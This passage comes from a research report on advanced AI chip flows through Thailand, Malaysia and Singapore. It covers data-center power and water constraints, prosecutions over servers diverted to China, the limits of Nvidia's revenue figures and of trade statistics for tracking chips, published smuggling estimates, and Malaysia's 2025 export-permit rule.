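If all 3,400 megawatts of servers ran at full power in buildings with a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, the data centers would draw about 4,400 megawatts, or around 12% of Thailand's record demand of roughly 37,000 megawatts. Thailand has for years had more power plants than it needs, so the more immediate problem is delivering electricity to where companies want to build. The BOI's board met energy agencies in May and focused on urgent supply for the eastern region, where DAMAC and Bridge plan their sites.

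Thailand's state utility, EGAT, runs the national transmission grid and sells most of its electricity to two distribution companies, which resell it to customers. In November 2025 the country's energy policy council decided to let EGAT sell directly to data-center companies that need at least 200 megawatts, The Nation Thailand reports. DAMAC's 200-megawatt site would qualify. Bridge's site would need about 175 megawatts including cooling, so it would fall short of the threshold unless Bridge could also count other sites.

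A separate reform would let a data center buy power directly from a solar or wind farm elsewhere in Thailand and pay a fee to use the public grid. In May the government had not yet announced the fee or who could take part. A high fee could make direct purchase pointless, since a data center can also buy clean power through a special utility tariff.

Supplying data centers with enough renewable power is a bigger problem. At the same May meeting, the BOI approved an 89-megawatt wind farm. Because the wind often drops, the farm might average 25 to 30 megawatts, about a tenth of what DAMAC's site would draw at full load.

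By July the BOI had also set up a subcommittee to examine projects before they can receive incentives. According to Southeast Asia Infrastructure, it will check their resource use, environmental effects and sources of clean energy. The review gives the government more leverage over companies that want the tax break than over those that would build without it.

### Water in the eastern provinces

Many of the new sites are in Chonburi and Chachoengsao, east of Bangkok. The region's reservoirs also supply farms, petrochemical plants and the beach resort of Pattaya. The reservoirs fill during the rainy season, and the water has to last through several dry months, when data centers need just as much cooling. In 2005 a drought nearly shut down factories there.

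At full load, DAMAC's and Bridge's sites would together need about 15 million liters of water a day if they used evaporation for all their cooling, by the same calculation as for Johor. That is as much as 75,000 people would use at 200 liters each. The region could probably supply this in a normal year, but in a drought the government might have to choose between data centers and factories that employ far more people. Sealed cooling would avoid that choice but would use more electricity, and the BOI is already looking for extra electricity supply in the region.

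### The Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send American AI servers to China without a license. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that between 2024 and 2025, the defendants had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer. The indictment calls the buyer only "Company-1" and alleges that it sent servers on to customers in China while false documents described it as the end user.

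Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's summary, though press reports often give that figure as the amount diverted. The only figure the summary gives for servers sent to China is at least $510 million, from late April to mid-May 2025. At $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million would buy roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips.

If all $2.5 billion worth went to China, one intermediary would have supplied between 40,000 and 67,000 chips. Depending on the chip model, they would equal about 15% to 22% of the smuggled computing power in ChinaTalk's central estimate for China.

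Prosecutors also say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to see in place of servers that had already left. If so, inspectors would need to see the servers running, because counting machines in a warehouse is weak evidence that the chips are still there.

#### Pleas and new charges

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it doesn't prove the charges against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

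Supermicro is not a defendant. It says the men acted against its policies and that it is cooperating with the government. It has cut ties with all three.

On December 8 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that he, Liaw and Chang diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. When US authorities put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November, they had cited only a risk of diversion.

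Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that Shao financed purchases and hid that they were for Megaspeed and customers in China, including a conglomerate with military ties. After Supermicro's compliance staff blocked sales to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly tried to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company.

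Shao is also a fugitive, and it is unclear whether he has a lawyer. Megaspeed, which is not a defendant, has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. Shortly before the new charges, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but he promised to investigate further.

### Was Company-1 Thai?

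The link to Thailand comes from Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and said that Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing.

Import records give some support to the claim that OBON is Company-1. According to the indictment, Supermicro audited Company-1 and paused its shipments in October 2024. OBON's server imports fell steeply at about that time, then climbed in April and May 2025, the months in which prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China. The rise is weaker evidence because any Thai buyer had reason to hurry before May 15, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, but the planned rule doesn't explain the earlier fall. Together with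 Bloomberg's sources, the records make it fairly likely that OBON is Company-1.

They don't show where the servers went next, so the claim about Alibaba depends entirely on the unnamed sources. Alibaba said it has no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, according to The Star's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

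The report is awkward for Thailand because OBON helped to create Siam AI, the country's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, previously ran OBON. He told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he started Siam AI, and that Siam AI was not involved in any smuggling and imports chips for its own use. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment, and a Thai government spokesperson declined to discuss the matter.

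### The case that names Thailand

Prosecutors in Atlanta charged three other people in March 2026 with trying to send chips to China through Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*, one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, claiming to represent a Thai company. Of these servers, 600 contained chips that required a license for export to China.

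The group paid more than $20 million in advance. The California seller then noticed that a company in China was involved and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the emails about a compliance review. The chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand and failed. The sale was never completed. In April 2024, the group tried to order 500 more servers under another Thai company's name, but that order was not completed either. These are accusations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

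In this case, checks by the seller and the chipmaker stopped buyers who, according to prosecutors, had little more than a company name. The same checks would have been less likely to stop Company-1, which took delivery of its servers in Southeast Asia and allegedly had help from inside the manufacturer.

### US plans and Bangkok's response

Bloomberg reports that before November 2026 the United States had planned or considered controls on chip shipments to Thailand three times but had never put any into effect. One draft was specifically about smuggling.

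After BIS announced its new license requirement for Thailand and four other countries on November 16, Thai officials mostly played down the effects. Chayawadee Chai-anant, an assistant governor of the central bank, said that the impact should be limited if Thai businesses can meet the US requirements, but that future data-center investment could suffer.

Narit Therdsteerasukdi, who heads the BOI, was more confident. In Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026), he said that Thailand's main rivals face the same rule, that approved projects are already transparent and that most of the large digital investors are American. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia do face the same rule. But his point about American investors is truer of the number of well-known companies than of the amount invested, since TikTok's approval alone is more than three times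 what Amazon, Google and Microsoft have pledged.

The commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, said the United States supplies only 0.7% of the chips Thailand imports. Bangkokbiznews also reports that she gave a preliminary share of 6% to 7% for the products in the US notice. Neither figure is a good measure of the rule's effect, because AI servers assembled in Taiwan or elsewhere also need a US license. Suphajee cautioned that import figures are not enough, since the rule also covers renting out computing power.

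Under the US chip rules, Thai operators would have to find out who owns each customer and whether it passes its computing power on to someone else, according to an industry source cited in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). They may also lose business to American cloud companies, which can use an exemption.

The new rule may affect TikTok's project less than the project's size suggests. The company already needed a license to own advanced AI chips in Thailand, and the new rule doesn't restrict ordinary servers. The rule would matter if TikTok also planned to rent AI chips from a Thai or foreign owner, as ByteDance does in Malaysia.

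## What trade statistics and Nvidia's accounts show about chip flows

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the $3.2 billion gap as possible evidence of smuggling. The gap is the strongest sign of diversion in the public trade statistics, although legitimate trade could explain part of it.

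Researchers use three kinds of records to follow chips through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's accounts divide its revenue by country. Customs data give the value of goods that cross a border. Mirror statistics, which Juniewicz used, compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. None of these records covers rentals, because a Chinese company that rents a server in Johor neither buys it from Nvidia nor takes it through customs.

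### Nvidia's revenue by country

In the financial year ending January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. That was about 18% of its total, and more than it attributed to Taiwan ($20.6 billion) or China ($17.1 billion). In one quarter the share reached 22%, which made Singapore look like Nvidia's largest market outside the United States. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable chatbot, US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter about shipments to China.

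Very little of this hardware went to Singapore. Nvidia was dividing its sales by billing location, the country to which it sends the invoice. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered in Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). One percent of Nvidia's annual revenue of about $130 billion is $1.3 billion, so about 94% or more of the sales billed to Singapore must have been for deliveries elsewhere. Large companies often buy equipment for many countries through one office, so a server billed to Singapore could be in Johor, Tokyo or Texas.

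The minister said the chips in Singapore mainly serve large enterprises and the government. Still, $1.3 billion would buy more than 40,000 chips at $30,000 each, so the low percentage doesn't rule out a large smuggling case.

In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia began dividing its revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters. The old method can't have been based on shipping destination, since Nvidia shipped so little to Singapore, though The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) describes it that way.

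Under the new method, the United States accounted for $149.6 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, or 69%. Its share a year earlier, under the old method, was 47%. The new method probably explains part of the increase, because a purchase by an American company's Singapore office now counts as American.

The new figures are no better at showing where chips are. Nvidia cautions in its accounts, reproduced on edgar.tools, that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the customer's headquarters. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, which resell the chips. For example, the chips that Indosat bought for INF Tech went first to Aivres in California, so Nvidia would count that sale as American even though the servers are in Jakarta and their user is in Shanghai.

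### Servers billed to Singapore and sent to Malaysia

A fraud case in Singapore illustrates how a server can end up far from where it was invoiced. On February 27, 2025, prosecutors charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use their servers. Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly told one supplier in 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user, according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025). Prosecutors accuse the other two, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, of making the same kind of false claim about Aperia International, where they were chief executive and head of sales.

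Two weeks later, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million, as The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025) reports. That would be about 0.3% of Nvidia's annual revenue, within the 1% the minister had mentioned.

In April 2026, police also charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell between November 2023 and February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Charges against four companies followed in July.

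On November 13 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Two companies where he held senior posts had acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. Five people and six companies now face charges, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The defendants are presumed innocent.

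Early investigations found that Dell and Supermicro servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, as Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports. Each kind of record would put the same servers in a different place:

| Record | Where it would put the servers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue, if Dell or Supermicro bought the chips directly | United States |
| The server maker's invoice | Singapore |
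| Singapore's export records, if the exporter declared the servers correctly | Malaysia |
| Police findings made public so far | Malaysia, with any later destination unknown |

The charges are for fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, a position its home affairs ministry restated in November 2026. Even a guilty verdict might therefore not establish whether the chips reached China.

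### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Customs data are better evidence of location because they record where goods go rather than where invoices go. Taiwan's figures are the most useful for tracking shipments to Malaysia, since Taiwanese factories assemble many of the world's AI servers.

Customs officers classify goods by an international system of product codes, in which longer codes are more specific. No code is reserved for advanced AI chips. Nvidia puts its eight-chip server systems under 8471.50, which covers processing units, and its separate AI processors and graphics cards under 8473.30, which covers computer parts, according to TrendForce (2025). The broader heading 8471 covers all kinds of computers, including laptops, and even 8471.50 includes ordinary servers.

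The resulting totals can include a lot of ordinary equipment. For example, Federal Reserve staff (2026) compiled a monthly series of worldwide "AI-related" imports. It starts at about $24 billion in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released, when AI servers were a small part of the computer trade.

Taiwan's exports to Malaysia nevertheless rose too fast for ordinary computers to be a likely explanation. They reached $1.87 billion in March 2025 and a record $2.74 billion in April. The total for the first four months was $6.45 billion, more than in all of 2024, according to SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025). SemiMedia describes all of this as GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia makes, but the codes aren't specific enough to confirm that.

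Some of the increase was probably a rush to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, as an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware suggested. The analyst also said Malaysian companies might process the goods and send them elsewhere.

#### What happened in 2026

Taiwan's total exports reached a record $82.4 billion in August 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, and AI hardware was a leading cause, according to Business Today's *Taiwan’s Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia’s E&E Sector* (2026). But this total covers every product and destination, so shipments to Malaysia could have fallen while it rose.

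Malaysia's server imports may have fallen. The country's statistics department, DOSM, recorded 18.7 billion ringgit of capital-goods imports in April 2026, down 20.7% from a year earlier, and an 18.3% fall in May. Capital goods include servers, but also aircraft and factory machines.

In April 2025, Malaysia's capital-goods imports were about 23.6 billion ringgit, and Taiwan's $2.74 billion of shipments was worth about 12 billion. If most of those shipments counted as capital goods, they made up nearly half of the category. If servers caused the whole 4.9 billion ringgit decline, Malaysia would still have imported about 60% as much server equipment in April 2026 as in the record month. The ringgit's rise of about 7% against the dollar also explains some of the decline. Imports most likely fell from the 2025 rush but stayed high.

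No comparable surge stands out for Indonesia, and a national total might not reveal one. The $100 million Indosat spent on INF Tech's racks would be less than 4% of what Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in April 2025. Records that name the importer, like those Bloomberg used to follow OBON's server imports into Thailand, are more useful in a smaller market.

### From import value to a number of chips

Taiwan's $2.74 billion of shipments to Malaysia in April 2025 probably contained between 31,000 and 110,000 AI chips. The estimate depends on two assumptions.

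One is the share of AI hardware in April's total, which could be anywhere from about 80% to 100%. The lower figure assumes that trade in ordinary equipment was still as large as in 2024, when Taiwan's exports in these categories averaged less than $540 million a month.

The other assumption is the price per chip, including its share of the server. Prices in known cases differ widely:

- Servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026 were worth about $180,000 each, or $22,500 per chip if each server held eight.
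- Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies $25,000 per chip in the Singapore fraud case.
- Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip for complete Blackwell racks.
- ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster would cost about $69,000 per chip.

The following range uses $25,000 and $70,000 as its limits. The power needs are the earlier Johor estimates of about 1.4 kilowatts of IT load for an H100 and 2 kilowatts for a B200.

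| Step | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded value | $2.74 billion | $2.74 billion |
| Share that is AI hardware | 80% | 100% |
| Price per chip | $70,000 | $25,000 |
| Number of chips | About 31,000 B200s | About 110,000 H100s |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | About 78,000 | About 110,000 |
| IT power needed | About 63 MW | About 153 MW |

The range for computing power is much narrower than the range for the number of chips, because more expensive chips are also faster. Customs values are therefore a better guide to how much computing power arrived than to how many chips did.

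#### Could Johor have used them?

Johor has recently added 25 to 29 megawatts of data center capacity a month. At that rate, one month's imports would have filled two to six months of new capacity. The full $6.45 billion of imports from January to April 2025 would have needed about 150 to 360 megawatts, or five months to a little over a year of growth.

Malaysia could have absorbed that hardware by early 2026 if AI took up most of its new space. The import surge can therefore be explained without smuggling, though it doesn't rule smuggling out. The high and low estimates for the four months differ by about 200 megawatts, enough to power roughly 100,000 B200s, so thousands of chips could have left the country without creating an obvious mismatch between imports and data center capacity.

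Ordinary cloud services also used some of that capacity, so electricity readings from individual buildings would be a better check, as they would be for Megaspeed.

Re-exports create another error. A server that stops in Malaysia on its way to Japan may appear in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia, depending on the destination the exporter gave. Malaysia also receives servers from countries other than Taiwan, which would raise the total.

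False declarations can remove shipments from the relevant trade codes. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that were declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Another shipment, worth $12.2 million, was labeled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both were headed elsewhere in Asia. An analyst who searched only for servers would have missed the second shipment, and possibly the first.

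Customs data work better for whole countries over several years, because timing matters less. Epoch AI combined customs records with domestic production figures and estimated that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. About 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and about 18% is in the rest of the world, so Southeast Asia's share must be below 18%. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so a Johor cluster that ByteDance rents counts toward Malaysia's share.

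### When two countries' records disagree

A shipment from Malaysia to China should be recorded as both a Malaysian export and a Chinese import. A smuggler has good reason to falsify the export declaration, because an honest one could expose a breach of US controls. The importer has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs because, as Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. Smuggling can therefore produce the pattern Juniewicz found, with China recording far more servers imported from Malaysia than Malaysia records as exports to China.

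The difference is too large for freight costs to explain. Importers usually include freight and insurance in a shipment's value and exporters don't, but for something as valuable as an AI server this adds only a few percent. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January also account for little of the difference over two years.

A more serious objection is that countries assign origin differently. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a Malaysian factory assembles a server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. When the distributor sends it to Shenzhen, China can record an import from Malaysia, so the two countries' records disagree even though no one misreported anything.

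*How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, points out that UN data treat Hong Kong as separate from China for customs purposes, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong can count as an export twice. The paper also found that the United States reported importing only $40 billion of chips in 2023, out of world exports of about $800 billion, although it uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips. Many chips enter the country inside finished products, which are recorded under different trade codes.

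Some of the servers may also have been legal. Nvidia's H20 chips needed no US license until April 2025, and China bought almost $18 billion worth of them. If a sixth of those chips entered China through another country in servers of Malaysian origin, they could account for nearly all of the $3.2 billion. A sixth seems like a lot for one indirect route, but a smaller share could still explain part of the gap.

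If restricted servers made up all of the $3.2 billion, that would represent about 94,000 to 128,000 chips at the original prices in Epoch AI's cases, $25,000 to $34,000 each. Smuggled chips can resell for up to twice as much. If the values declared in China reflected resale prices, the number could be below 50,000. Shipment records could narrow this down by showing which companies sent the servers, which models they contained and whether they passed through Hong Kong.

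### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI made its April 2026 estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents without relying on trade statistics. It estimated the total both from how many chips left legitimate suppliers and from how many went on sale in China.

For the supply side, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that described nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption was that a quarter of diverted computing power had been detected, with a range from 10% to 80%. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

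For the sales side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, which gave a median of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI combined the two sides to get its final figure.

The American think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' descriptions of their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these figures patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several can advertise the same ones.

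| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's chip count is only 23% higher than ChinaTalk's. The gap in computing power is wider because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more Blackwell chips in 2025, citing market reports that B200s were widely available in China.

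These estimates all depend on CNAS's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its sales-side method on the same work. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller handles, all three totals could be wrong in the same direction.

#### Two cases behind most of the known total

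The supply side of Epoch AI's estimate relies heavily on Supermicro and Megaspeed. They account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of diversion cases, or 89%.

For Supermicro, the list includes all $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 bought. Prosecutors say most of these went to China but give a specific value for only $510 million. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for anything from half to all of the total.

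Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or into storage, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips were smuggled.

If the list counted only $510 million for the Supermicro case and nothing for Megaspeed, its total would fall to about 59,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate would not fall by the same proportion, because the model already discounts both cases and the sales side is separate. But the outcome of these two investigations could change the estimate more than many smaller prosecutions would.

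The Singapore fraud case matters much less. Epoch AI estimates that the $390 million in the case corresponds to about 15,600 chips, including roughly 10,000 for Aperia. At eight chips each, the 917 servers in the November charges would hold about 7,300 chips, so the Aperia figure is plausible if the company also sold servers to other buyers. It is less clear whether the chips should count as smuggled, since Singapore has traced the servers only as far as Malaysia.

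A September study by C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, used a narrower method. It examined six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents and trade data. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the true amount. This kind of count is easier to check than a model's estimate, but it misses AI servers listed as something else in a shipment's papers.

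## Malaysia's 2025 permit rule and its enforcement

Since July 14, 2025, companies have had to notify the Malaysian government at least 30 days before exporting advanced AI chips or moving them through Malaysia to another country, and they may also need a permit. The rule is aimed at diversion and does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Johor, because those chips stay in Malaysia.

### What the rule covers

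Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the rule in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). It requires a Strategic Trade Permit, with immediate effect, for every export, transshipment and transit of high-performance US AI chips. Transit can include goods that never leave the plane or ship that brought them, but the definition in the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) excludes a foreign ship's lawful passage through Malaysia.

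MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) sets out the technical details. It copies the US thresholds for chip speed and applies them to servers as well as single chips. Nvidia's H20 falls just below the threshold, because its published speed gives a total processing performance of about 2,370 and the controls on chips of its density start at 2,400. Exporters can therefore ship H20s from Malaysia without giving notice, although the United States requires a license for H20s bound for China.

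MITI's announcement mentioned only American chips, but the directive is not limited to them, as the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim points out in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). It would also cover a Chinese-made chip that was fast enough.

#### A weapons law applied to AI chips

The permit rule's legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Malaysia has this law because a 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges all countries to control materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as the trade ministry (MITI) explains in *Strategic Trade Act 2010*. Goods on the act's Strategic Items List need a permit to leave the country. MITI had not put AI chips on that list as a category, so it used Section 12, a catch-all clause for unlisted goods.

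Section 12 applies when an exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods will be used for a "restricted activity". The act defines this as work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work. Someone selling H100s to a Chinese chatbot developer would usually have no reason to suspect either. Rahmat Lim concluded that, on a plain reading, that seller would not have to notify anyone.

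MITI interprets the requirement more broadly in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, which tells exporters to file a form whenever a product meets the technical specification or they can't tell whether it does. Most legitimate companies will probably comply, since filing a form is much cheaper than a trial. But a smuggler's lawyer could argue that the act never required this filing. Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would remove that defense, because listed goods need a permit whatever their use.

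The maximum penalties depend on intent:

| Offense | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, or with knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of 10 million ringgit, or both | Fine of 20 million ringgit |
| Unintentional, or without knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of 5 million ringgit, or both | Fine of 10 million ringgit |

The fine of 20 million ringgit is about $4.9 million, roughly the price of 160 chips at $30,000 each. The servers that customs seized at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 were worth more than twice as much. For a company moving chips on that scale, the threat of prison for its managers and the loss of the goods should matter more than the fine.

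### A server that leaves and a rack that stays

Suppose a Malaysian compute-rental firm wants to sell ten used H100 servers, with 80 chips, to a buyer in Shanghai. It would have to go through these steps:

1. The firm checks the chip against the directive. The H100 is far above the main threshold, so the directive covers the whole server.
2. At least 30 days before shipping, it emails a form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat. The form asks for the model and quantity, the route, the end user's name and address, the intended use, and whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions.
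3. The secretariat replies that the firm does or does not need a permit.
4. If it does, the firm applies, attaching the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export license, which is permission from the country of origin to send the goods on to a third country.

The sale would probably fail at the last step, because the January 2026 easing of US controls covered only chips sent to China from the United States, and BIS would likely refuse a license for H100s coming from Malaysia. Malaysia thus relies on an American decision, but it gains its own grounds to stop the servers at the airport and prosecute the seller. The rule also applies in Malaysia's free trade zones. The ministry advises exporters to watch for shell companies, large orders from unknown buyers, and goods sent to a free zone with no clear onward destination.

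Now suppose the same firm imports a rack of 72 B200s, installs it in Johor and rents it to the same company in Shanghai. The firm needs no Malaysian import license. It also files no form, because the rack stays in Johor. Only data crosses the border, and the directive lists only hardware. The data center doesn't have to tell the government who its end users are, according to Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The rule would apply only if the owner later sent the rack abroad, for example to sell it.

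Nvidia requires more of its partners than Malaysian law does. According to Teoh, they must pass on some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. That cap is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's plan to use an entire cluster at Aolani that would be far larger than everything else Aolani runs. Nvidia may measure the cap by something other than chips, or may not apply it to every firm.

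Stephen Innes, an investment manager, told Bernama on the day of the announcement that the rule did not directly hinder Malaysia's data-center expansion, but that companies would have to watch their "sourcing, disclosure and compliance trail more carefully". His assessment was fair, because a business that rents out the use of chips in Malaysia rarely needs to export them.

### US pressure and the trade agreement

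Malaysia introduced the controls after pressure from Washington to stop chips reaching China, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. By then Singapore's fraud prosecution had drawn attention to servers sent to Malaysia, and Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia had reached a record. Malaysia was also negotiating with the United States, which had set a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods, raised it to 25% and later cut it to 19%, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. The permit rule was an easy way to show cooperation, although neither government has publicly described it as part of a tariff bargain.

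Export controls became part of the trade agreement that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed on October 26, 2025. The text in MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process. Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not undermine those controls. It agrees to cooperate, as far as its laws allow, in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the US Entity List. In return, the United States "may" take this cooperation into account when it applies its own export controls, but it is not required to.

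MITI described the agreement's article more mildly in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). It wrote that the article "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive technology and leaves Malaysia's decisions to Malaysian law. The second point is right, since Malaysia would choose how to carry out its commitment. But the answer omits the strongest part of the article, Malaysia's promise to align with all US controls.

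That promise could eventually extend to rentals. BIS did not restrict ordinary remote access when the two leaders signed, but has done so since November 2026. Malaysia would have to align its own rules with the new US limits if "in force" means in force at any given time, but not if it means in force at signing. The Malaysian government has a good reason to prefer the second reading, though the wording fits the first at least as well.

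Neither reading matters until the agreement takes effect, 60 days after the two sides notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures. The agreement was still unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, promised to consult members of parliament before the government decided whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

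By late November the two governments were still arguing over the tariff. The United States was considering new duties over excess industrial capacity under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which lets it respond to trade practices it finds unfair. Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reports Johari as saying that Washington had indicated a range of 18% to 25%, and that Malaysia would negotiate until the first quarter of 2027 to keep the total at 19% or less. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports his argument that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having been among the first to sign. The export-control terms therefore appear to have no legal force yet, but Malaysia has a strong interest in following them anyway.

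### The enforcement record

MITI does not appear to have published how many notices it has received under the rule, or how many permits it has granted or refused. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether legitimate exporters use the system or whether officials ever refuse a permit. The government also hasn't announced any convictions for exporting AI chips without a permit.

The main public results of enforcement are the mid-2026 seizures of mislabeled servers. Smugglers who lie to customs won't notify the trade ministry a month in advance, so these cases depend more on inspections and tips than on the notice system. After a seizure, the permit rule could let prosecutors charge more than a false declaration, but they may have to show that the exporter had reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction.

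In July 2025 MITI said the measure was meant to "close regulatory gaps" while it considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List. A year later it had not added them. Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still described the chips as "unlisted" goods and cited the security exception in the trade rules and the same UN resolution on weapons.

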